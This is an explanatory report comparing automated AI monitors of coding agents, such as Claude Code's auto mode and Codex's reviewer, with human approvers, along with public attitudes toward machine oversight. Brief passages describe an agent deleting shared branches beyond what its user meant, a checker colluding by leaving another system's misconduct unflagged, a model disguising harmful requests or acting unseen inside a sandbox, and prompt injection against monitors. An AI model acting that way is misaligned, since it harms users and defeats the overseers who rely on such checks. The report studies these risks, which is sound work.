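# Public resistance to AI-based oversight that outperforms human oversight

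## What is AI-based oversight, and what would it mean for it to outperform people?

In AI-based oversight, an automated system checks another AI system's outputs or actions and may block, flag or score them. An everyday case is the oversight of coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Some of those commands do irreversible damage. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

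In the older arrangement, the agent shows the user such a command and waits for a yes or no. The newer arrangement uses a second AI model, which reads the user's messages and the proposed command, then allows or blocks the command. Anthropic's engineers hide the agent's own explanations from this second model so that a persuasive excuse cannot affect its decision. They designed it to block a deletion like this one, because the request was vague and the loss permanent. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the automated check would become the standard setting for individual and team subscribers. It cited a test in which the check stopped more dangerous commands than human approvers did.

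### Who decides, and when

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, sets out the usual terms for oversight, which depend on when a person acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In fully automated checking, a machine also does the approving, and no person looks at ordinary cases.

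Working systems mix these. Claude Code's automated check hands control back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent may work freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

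Involving a person in a decision does not guarantee that they influence the result. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person employed to approve decisions a computer has already made adds only a "veneer" of human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That standard applies equally well to AI-based oversight, so the two can be compared.

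### Why use AI to check AI?

The argument for AI-based oversight starts from the limited time people have to check an AI system's work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the example of a robot that learns to clean an office. Its owner could judge the work well by inspecting the room for hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training attempt. Training therefore relies on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under a rug. The paper called this problem scalable oversight. The term now also covers methods meant to keep supervision reliable, usually with the help of AI, when an AI system's work is too abundant or too difficult for people to check unaided.

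AI can produce too much work for people to review, or work too difficult for them to understand, and the problem of volume has come first. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect volume to overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that auditors question the responsible staff, without AI assistance, and halt work that nobody on the team can explain, rather than relying on more machine checking.

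Most research on scalable oversight has gone the other way and enlisted AI as a helper, with people in different seats:

- In AI feedback, a model grades or corrects another model's answers during training, often against written principles. People write the principles, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as a partial substitute for continuous human judgment.
- A critique model points out flaws in an answer, and a person still gives the verdict. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which people with such critiques caught more bugs in AI-written code than people without them.
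- In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that a person can recognise a flaw, once an opponent has exposed it, that the same person would never have found alone.
- An automated monitor watches a system in use and flags or blocks its actions, as in Claude Code. People set the rules and handle the cases that the monitor refers to them.

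The evidence for debate is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it on scientific and technical topics that few members of the public know. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI models acting as judges made no comparable gain in most settings. The higher score is still poor for a choice between two statements, although the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start from a false belief. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading laboratory uses protocols of this kind in production. Monitors, by contrast, already decide what agents may do on customers' machines, so the claim that AI oversees AI better than people do is mainly about monitors.

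### What "outperform" means

Any checker that must stop or allow an action can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Checker stops it | Checker allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous action** | Catch | Miss |
| **Harmless action** | False alarm | Correct pass |

The catch rate is the share of truly dangerous or wrong actions that the checker stops; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly stops. Neither number is enough alone, since a checker that blocked everything would have a perfect catch rate and no use. Expected loss puts the two together with their costs. Let *p* be the share of actions that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, *M* the average cost of a miss, *A* the average cost of a false alarm and *R* the cost of carrying out one check. The expected loss per action is then

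*L* = *p*(1 − *c*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*fA* + *R*

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. An automated checker catches nine of the ten but also stops 99 of the 990 harmless actions. A human reviewer catches seven and wrongly stops ten. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 20, the checker's errors do 20 + 99 = 119 units of harm and the reviewer's do 60 + 10 = 70, so the reviewer does better overall despite catching fewer dangerous actions. If a miss does 100 units of harm, the checker does better, with a total of 199 to the reviewer's 310. The two are equal when a miss is 44.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

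Those sums leave out *R*. If reading each request adds a tenth of a unit, the human total in the first case rises from 70 to 170, which is higher than the machine's. OpenAI's count suggests that much of the practical appeal of automated checking comes from reducing *R*, since only three of the 720 interruptions under manual approval remained.

Anthropic faced the same trade-off with a real checker, in which a fast filter flags actions and a slower model then reconsiders the flagged ones. The filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, which is an assumption and not Anthropic's figure, the second stage would remove about 809 false alarms in every 10,000 actions and let through about one more dangerous action. The second stage is therefore worth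 adding unless a miss does more harm than about 780 false alarms. A false alarm usually means one retry for the agent, so deleting a production database could easily do more harm than 780 false alarms, but losing a scratch file would not. On the same assumption, five of every six blocks would still fall on harmless actions, so a user who judged the checker by its blocks alone would think it worse than it is.

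The 17% figure is also based on only 52 dangerous actions, so a single case changes it by about two percentage points. A catch rate for "dangerous actions" depends on the mix of dangers tested as well as on the checker. OpenAI's reviewer stopped 99.3% of test cases in three categories of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, but 90.3% of cases in which the agent, without any attacker, went beyond what the user had authorised.

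Whether AI outperforms people also depends on whether "people" means a tired user, a trained reviewer or a person with an AI assistant. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), non-experts answered hard questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than people alone. The evidence is slim, with results from only four participants per task, but it suggests that an AI can outperform an unaided person and still do worse than a person with an AI assistant.

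### Three claims that people run together

Catch rates and expected losses are relevant to the claim that the machine is better on average. People often make two further claims alongside it, and each needs its own support.

One way for AI oversight to outperform people is to do better in the worst case. A checker can have a low average loss and still fail in the situation that matters most. Thousands of human approvers make different mistakes on different days, but a single model that serves every user has the same blind spot everywhere, so an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. The checker may also share a weakness with the system it checks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and the DeepMind paper considers collusion, in which a checker with bad aims deliberately leaves another system's misconduct unflagged.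 Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled their reviewer into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could submit a request that looks innocent or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer can't see it.

Ordinary testing reveals little about an AI overseer's worst case. Even if the overseer misses nothing in 1,000 trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, and the trials don't measure how it would handle an attack that nobody thought to include. The worst case for human approvers is just as hard to measure, and a clever deception may fool them too.

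The other claim is that the machine has the right to decide. An accountant may know better than her client what to do with the client's savings, but the client still has the right to decide how to spend them. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, and that organisations using these systems assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation would not meet this duty by using an AI overseer instead, however high its catch rate. Whether effective oversight can still lack legitimacy is a question about authority, and performance is at most part of the answer.

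A person can accept the first claim and doubt the others without contradiction. Anthropic does something close to this. It made the automated check standard because the average results favoured it, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A survey respondent who insists on a human's final word may be misjudging the averages, may accept them but worry about a rare disaster, or may think that such decisions belong to people.

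The central hypothesis is that dread and unfamiliarity sustain the preference for human control. Risk researchers measure both. Dread is the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or imposed on people, and unfamiliarity is the sense that it is new, unobservable, delayed in its effects or poorly understood by science. If the hypothesis is right, the preference should be strongest among people who rate AI-based oversight high on dread and unfamiliarity, persist among people who accept that the machine makes fewer serious errors, and weaken as the technology becomes familiar. If people who feel little dread and know the technology well want a human in charge just as often, something else must explain the preference, perhaps concern about the worst case or about who has the right to decide.

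Much of the available evidence on public reactions concerns self-driving cars, medical algorithms and automated flight. In those cases a machine takes over a task from a driver, doctor or pilot, whereas in AI-based oversight one machine checks another, so the findings apply to oversight only by analogy.

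## Does automated monitoring of AI catch more than human reviewers do?

The largest direct comparison is the test Anthropic cited when it made the automated check standard in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Each worked with the agent in a specially built environment and answered its permission prompts, which are requests to approve a command before it runs. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

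The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they stopped.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person allowed it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

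If a refusal from either the person or the machine had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the machine alone. People added little partly because they stopped so few commands of any kind, and partly because they tended to miss the same ones as the machine. They stopped six of the 116 commands that the machine let through. If their errors had been unrelated to the machine's, they would have stopped about 16, or 13.6%. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might contribute more, but that depends on how the person's decisions are combined with the machine's.

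### Why people miss so much

Anthropic attributes much of the gap to approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests accumulate. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the machine's rate stayed flat. But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the gap. If the testers had kept up their early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. Even at the start, they approved most of the dangerous commands. Some may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", and the prompts may not have given them much information to judge by.

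*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports that last suspicion. It examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of them. These prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, although the script could contain anything.

Anthropic's usage data also fit this explanation. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The 97% is weak evidence by itself, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The contrast with plans is more informative, because a plan describes what the agent intends to do, which gives the user something to assess. However, people also reject plans because they would rather do the job another way.

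Many users had already stopped answering the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Users cannot stop commands they never see, so the study's 13.6% figure may overstate how well manual approval works in practice.

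*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not. The respondents were volunteers and do not represent developers in general. Frequent approval also does not necessarily mean that they trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners' permission decisions, suggests that habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver can produce the same behaviour.

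Records of code review show a similar drift over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on public projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in those projects fell. The reviewers may have grown careless, or the AI agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality that could distinguish between these explanations.

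The drop in commenting also affects code written without AI. Bodkin and colleagues counted human review comments per thousand lines in public AI research projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers seem to be giving less attention to all code changes.

Human reviewers may miss problems without realizing it, so their confidence is weak evidence that their checking works. In a laboratory study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any outward sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects while highly confident, though they readily spotted faults that made a test fail.

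### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic designed and paid for the study, and it sells the product that performed better. It also gains when customers leave agents running for longer. The outside vendor recorded the answers, which reduces the risk of biased scoring, but Anthropic does not say in its account how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the machine's 89% is based on a narrower range of dangers than 1,053 trials would suggest. On his blog the day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that people tire of confirming actions. He also pointed to the 11% of commands that the machine allowed, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

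The sampling error on the human figure is about two percentage points either way, so chance is not a serious worry. A bigger concern is that the testers may not resemble real users, because they were working on code that was not theirs and losing a database would not have harmed them. A developer whose own project was at stake would probably look harder, but would need to catch about six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automated monitor.

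A careful expert might manage that, but the study had no such group. It shows only that the machine beats people clicking through prompts, not people at their best. In March, Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who already checked every action carefully.

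The planted commands also measure only catches. For false alarms, the best figure is the 0.4% from the March engineering post, which Anthropic measured on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. There is no matching figure for people. Suppose, generously, that they never stop a harmless command, and that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Using the notation of the expected-loss formula, the machine then does better when

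0.001 × (0.890 − 0.136) × *M* > 0.999 × 0.004 × *A*

or when a miss costs more than about 5.3 times as much as a false alarm. Most destructive commands would clear that bar easily. The calculation joins results from different tests and different versions of the check, so the exact ratio matters less than how low it is.

Data from real projects show the same pattern. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious from seven upward on a ten-point scale, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

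These figures also have weaknesses. The grading model may share blind spots with the checking model. Users chose their own settings, so those in auto mode may differ from the rest in skill or type of work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as readily as manual ones, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both groups.

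Still, the experiment tested people and the machine on identical commands, and the field data, which lack that control, come from real work. Together they are good evidence that the automated check is safer than permission prompts as most people use them.

### Harder tests of the machine

Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Some of the attacks were ones Anthropic had never seen. Among those, the revised check caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of the ones the original had caught, so the improvement was not just memorisation of known attacks.

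A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Anthropic's models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence for the automated check, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. The same evaluation found stronger evidence for automated checking in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with its reviewing agent switched on, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

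Auto mode's worst result comes from a study by researchers outside Anthropic. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or the risk was deliberately left vague. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions that followed and wrongly stopped nearly a third of the harmless actions it examined. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to a different workload and do not treat the two figures as contradictory. They also tested an earlier version than the one that became standard in August. No human reviewers took the same test, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done better, but it does show that 89% can't be treated as auto mode's catch rate in general.

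Vague requests such as "clean up old branches" are hard to judge because the danger depends on what the user has agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the automated check identified the risky operation but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

Outside reviewers struggle with such judgments too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among people who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The catch rate in these cases therefore depends partly on whose labels are used. The user knows what the request meant, an advantage that neither an outside reviewer nor a machine can match, but loses that advantage by approving the command without reading it.

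### Where people still do better

People do better in studies of other checking tasks, especially when judging is their only job. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The people were online workers not selected for fact-checking skill, and the answer key came from higher-quality human raters, so the overall result shows only that the AI beat ordinary raters.

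A larger study found AI and human reviewers almost equally accurate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments on 3,957 items, including possible deception by AI systems and unsafe plans by agents. Groups of three people, using their most common answer, were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Only the groups were right on 12.7% of all items, and only the model was right on 15.5%. In the planted-command test, by comparison, only the people were right in 0.6% of cases.

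The near-tie is partly a product of the study's design, since Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which models do poorly. Their results still suggest that people can recognise dangerous actions. When the groups read detailed agent plans that were unsafe, they judged 89.7% correctly, about the same as auto mode's catch rate on its own planted commands. The two tests used different materials, and three people have an advantage over one. But these raters had a plan in front of them and a direct question to answer, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task. The low figure of 13.6% probably reflects the conditions of routine approval more than the limits of human judgment.

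People also notice some kinds of problems that current AI reviewers tend to overlook. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined changes to instruction files, which contain standing rules for how a coding agent should behave in a project. A mistake in such a file can affect everything the agent does afterwards. Human reviewers had raised 1,962 concerns that the researchers checked and judged valid, and three AI reviewers found only 1.3% to 3.9% of them. The AI reviewers mostly missed rules that were false, out of date or unnecessary. For example, one rule required a version of a programming language that did not yet exist.

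That test could not have shown AI reviewers to be better than human ones, because its answer key consisted of problems that people had found. An AI reviewer got no credit for a valid concern that every person had missed. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. And human reviewers have an advantage only when they review the changes. Of the 2,870 sets of changes that Yang and colleagues examined, over 70% received no substantive review from anyone.

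Developers' choices about whose advice to follow are harder to interpret. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, a study of 300 open-source projects, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from human reviewers but 16.6% of those from AI agents. The AI suggestions may have been worse, and those that developers adopted added more length and complexity to the code. But a team that distrusts AI would also reject good suggestions. Only 928 of the 155,397 AI review conversations were about AI-written code, so the study provides little evidence about AI checking AI.

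In practice, some users hand over routine approvals and keep particular decisions for themselves. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that newer releases start in auto mode on every plan. But Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), an article for Anthropic about satisfied customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. That fits the evidence, because a miss does the most harm there and a person who expects danger is more likely to read the command.

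A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, kept control for a different reason. He set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and told Vorwerck that he did not like Claude "to just act on my behalf" in those conversations. He objected to the agent speaking for him at all, so a higher catch rate would not address that objection.

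## Do people prefer human control even when told the machine is better?

A preference for human control is clearest when nobody disputes which side performs better. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 US adults to suppose there was proof that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. Asked what they would then rely on, 81% chose a combination of AI and a human, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone.

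Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of low trust in AI, because people wanted a human's second opinion even if the human was less accurate. He may be right, but the question compared AI only with a human working alone, not with the two together, and many people would expect two readers to beat one. Suppose the AI misses one cancer in ten, the doctor misses two in ten, and their errors are unrelated. If the hospital follows up whenever either sees a problem, it will miss only one cancer in 50, though it will also follow up more healthy patients. Real errors often overlap, as they did in Anthropic's planted-command test, where people stopped hardly any of the commands the machine missed. Still, respondents who picked the combination may have been trying to pick the most accurate option.

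The 14% who wanted a human alone are a better measure of willingness to give up accuracy, though some of them may not have believed the premise. The question also didn't say what would happen if the AI and the doctor disagreed. The doctor might have the final word, or a disagreement might lead to another test, so the 81% probably includes people with quite different arrangements in mind.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults about AI's role in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call on these decisions without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% would keep AI out of them altogether. More would accept AI as an assistant, with 34% accepting it for hiring and 26% for parole. The respondents came from an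 online panel, not a random sample, but the panel would have to be enormously biased for a majority of US adults to favor letting AI make the final call.

Rutgers respondents were told nothing about accuracy, however, so they had to make their own assumptions about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. People who think this badly of AI would see no loss in keeping it out of parole decisions. The same applies to another Quinnipiac result, that 80% would be unwilling to take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. Some of them may object to taking orders from a machine, and others may expect it to be a bad boss.

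In Switzerland, demand for human control grew as AI improved. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked about 1,500 people in early 2022 and a similar number in mid-2023, after ChatGPT's release, the same questions. Respondents could choose from four levels of control: a human decides alone, a human decides with AI assistance, AI decides but a human can intervene, or AI decides alone. Support for human-only decisions rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. Acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven decisions in the survey.

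Two surveys 17 months apart can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, since much else happened in between. Even after the rise, about three-quarters of the answers allowed AI some part. The Swiss figures also cast doubt on the idea that resistance fades as people get used to a technology, as do two American polls. Rutgers found that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it, compared with half of all adults. In the Quinnipiac poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. But worry about AI in general differs from wanting a human to approve its decisions, and neither poll linked the two.

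### When people see the machine make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) let people watch a better machine at work and then bet money on it, whereas a poll can only ask them to imagine one. The title has become the usual name for choosing a human judge over an algorithm that performs as well or better.

In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict past students' percentile ranks among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group practised on 15 students and learned how far off their predictions were. Another saw the model's predictions and the true results, a third saw both sets of predictions, and the last had no practice.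 Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions chose it less often than people who had not. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both sets of predictions. The model had the smaller average error in practice for 610 of them, but those 610 were still among the least likely to choose it.

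Confidence ratings suggest why. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people with no practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's predictions. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people with no practice and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the model err reduced confidence in it in all four studies that varied what people saw, while seeing the human err reduced confidence in the human in only one, even though the human made larger errors.

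Some of this disappointment was fair. The experimenters had described the model as sophisticated, but it was off by about 23 percentiles on average. Guessing the 50th percentile every time would have given an average error of about 25, if the students were spread evenly. But the participants were off by about 27, so those who had seen both had no good reason to bet on themselves. Most people who said they had equal confidence in the two also chose the human. They seem to have treated the human as the default, to be replaced only if they had more confidence in the model.

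The effect persisted when the model had a bigger lead, though the bigger lead may have weakened it. In another task, people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice the model's. Calculated from the published test results, the correlation between having seen both forecasters and rejecting the model was about 0.38 in the first study and 0.15 in the larger of the two airline studies, which had 1,036 participants. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the size of the lead may not explain the difference.

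Two further results suggest that part of the aversion is attachment to one's own judgment. When Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, people chose the model more often than when the alternative was their own forecasts, although those who had seen it err were still less likely to choose it. When the researchers made success easier by widening the target from five percentiles to 20, more people chose their own forecasts over the model's. They had become more confident in their own forecasts, while their confidence in the model had not changed.

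By analogy, an AI overseer could lose its users' confidence even if it does better than they would. Users see the harmless commands it blocks and eventually suffer from a dangerous one it lets through. They rarely see a record of what they would have missed themselves, and many of Dietvorst's participants still chose the human after seeing such a record.

### Why other experiments find the opposite

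People often trust an algorithm more when they have not seen it fail. In Dietvorst's 2015 study, the groups that had no practice chose the model more often than the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point this out in *Algorithm appreciation* and object that other researchers cite the study as if it had found a general dislike of algorithms.

In their own experiments, Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and changed only the label. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and then guessed again. Half of them read that the figure was the average estimate of earlier participants, and the other half that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average. The researchers then measured how far people moved towards the advice:

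weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The score runs from 0, for ignoring the advice, to 1, for adopting it completely. It averaged 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. Someone who first guessed 180 pounds would therefore have come down to about 172 on the algorithm's advice and to 175 on the same advice from people. The man weighed 164 pounds, so relying more on the algorithm would have made the guess more accurate.

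People also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice when they predicted the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers who study judgment to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to give more weight to human advice. The preference for the algorithm also held when people could choose their adviser, with 39 of 52 choosing the algorithm over another participant.

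The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate, as it was in most of Dietvorst's studies. It also weakened among national security professionals who make forecasts as part of their work. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did and were less accurate as a result. If professional reviewers of AI systems behave the same way, experience could make them slower to accept an automated overseer that outperforms human reviewers.

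A more basic reason these experiments do not contradict the polls is that most of Logg's participants made the final decision themselves. They chose how far to follow the advice, and on average they moved only about halfway or less toward it, even when it came from an algorithm. A person can want a machine's advice and still refuse to let it decide, as many of those who would allow AI to assist with hiring presumably do.

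In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues pooled 163 such studies with more than 80,000 participants to try to explain when each preference appears. They propose that two perceptions matter: whether AI seems more capable than people at the task, and whether the task seems to require attention to the individual. The supplement gives the average effect for each of the four combinations, leaving out eight extreme results. The effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people prefer AI.

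| | Individual attention seems unnecessary | Individual attention seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI seems less capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable and the task seemed impersonal. Guessing a weight and forecasting a song's chart position fit this pattern. Dietvorst's results fit too, if seeing the model's mistakes made it seem less capable. Logg's attraction experiment fits less clearly, because people preferred the algorithm even though predicting romantic taste might seem to require attention to the individual.

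The figure of −0.43 is the most relevant here because it covers tasks at which AI seems more capable than people but which seem to need individual attention. People still preferred the human for these tasks. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer. Patients may prefer a doctor even when AI identifies the disease more accurately, because they feel that medical decisions require someone who understands their circumstances. This evidence suggests that telling people a machine is better will not always overcome their preference for a human.

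Results vary widely around these averages. Even in the combination most favourable to AI, the plausible range for a new group of participants runs from a slight preference for humans (−0.14) to a strong preference for AI (+0.67). The two perceptions also describe types of task rather than each participant's opinion, so some people in the "more capable" row may have thought the AI worse. Qin and colleagues also found that how analytical or emotional a task was did not predict a preference for AI, so the pattern is not just that people trust machines with logic and humans with feelings.

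It is unclear where AI-based oversight would fall in the table. Blocking a command that would wipe a disk looks like an impersonal task. But deciding whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" covers the shared server requires understanding what a particular user meant, and people might want a human to do that even if the machine were right more often.

What people say about AI may also differ from what they do. MIT Sloan reports that studies of attitudes found more favourable reactions to AI than studies of behaviour did. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a separate meta-analysis, in which people who had to decide whether to follow advice preferred it from a human, while people who only judged its quality showed no significant preference. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.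 A respondent to a telephone poll has less at stake than a patient or a developer, so polls could understate resistance as well as exaggerate it.

### What people choose when human control has a price

To learn how much people value human control, researchers have to let them trade it against something else. In a conjoint experiment, respondents see pairs of invented options that differ in several ways at once and choose the one they prefer. Because the researchers set each feature at random, the effects of the other features average out over thousands of choices. The difference between how often people choose options with a feature and options without it therefore shows how much that feature matters to them. This lets researchers infer how much people value human control from what they will give up for it, without asking them directly.

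Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, ran such an experiment with about 9,000 US adults in 2022. Half considered whether courts should jail defendants before trial, and half whether banks should approve loans. Each person compared ten pairs of decision-makers. For the courts, they saw how often defendants committed a crime after a mistaken release (similar to a miss) and how often the decision-maker wrongly jailed low-risk white and minority defendants (false alarms). For loans, they saw the rates of default and mistaken refusal.

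Some respondents faced only choices between a human and an algorithm. The performance figures for both came from the same random ranges, so neither had an advantage on average. These respondents chose the human about 54% of the time for the courts and 52% for loans, margins of 7.6 and 4.3 percentage points. Both majorities are far smaller than the near-unanimous ones in the polls.

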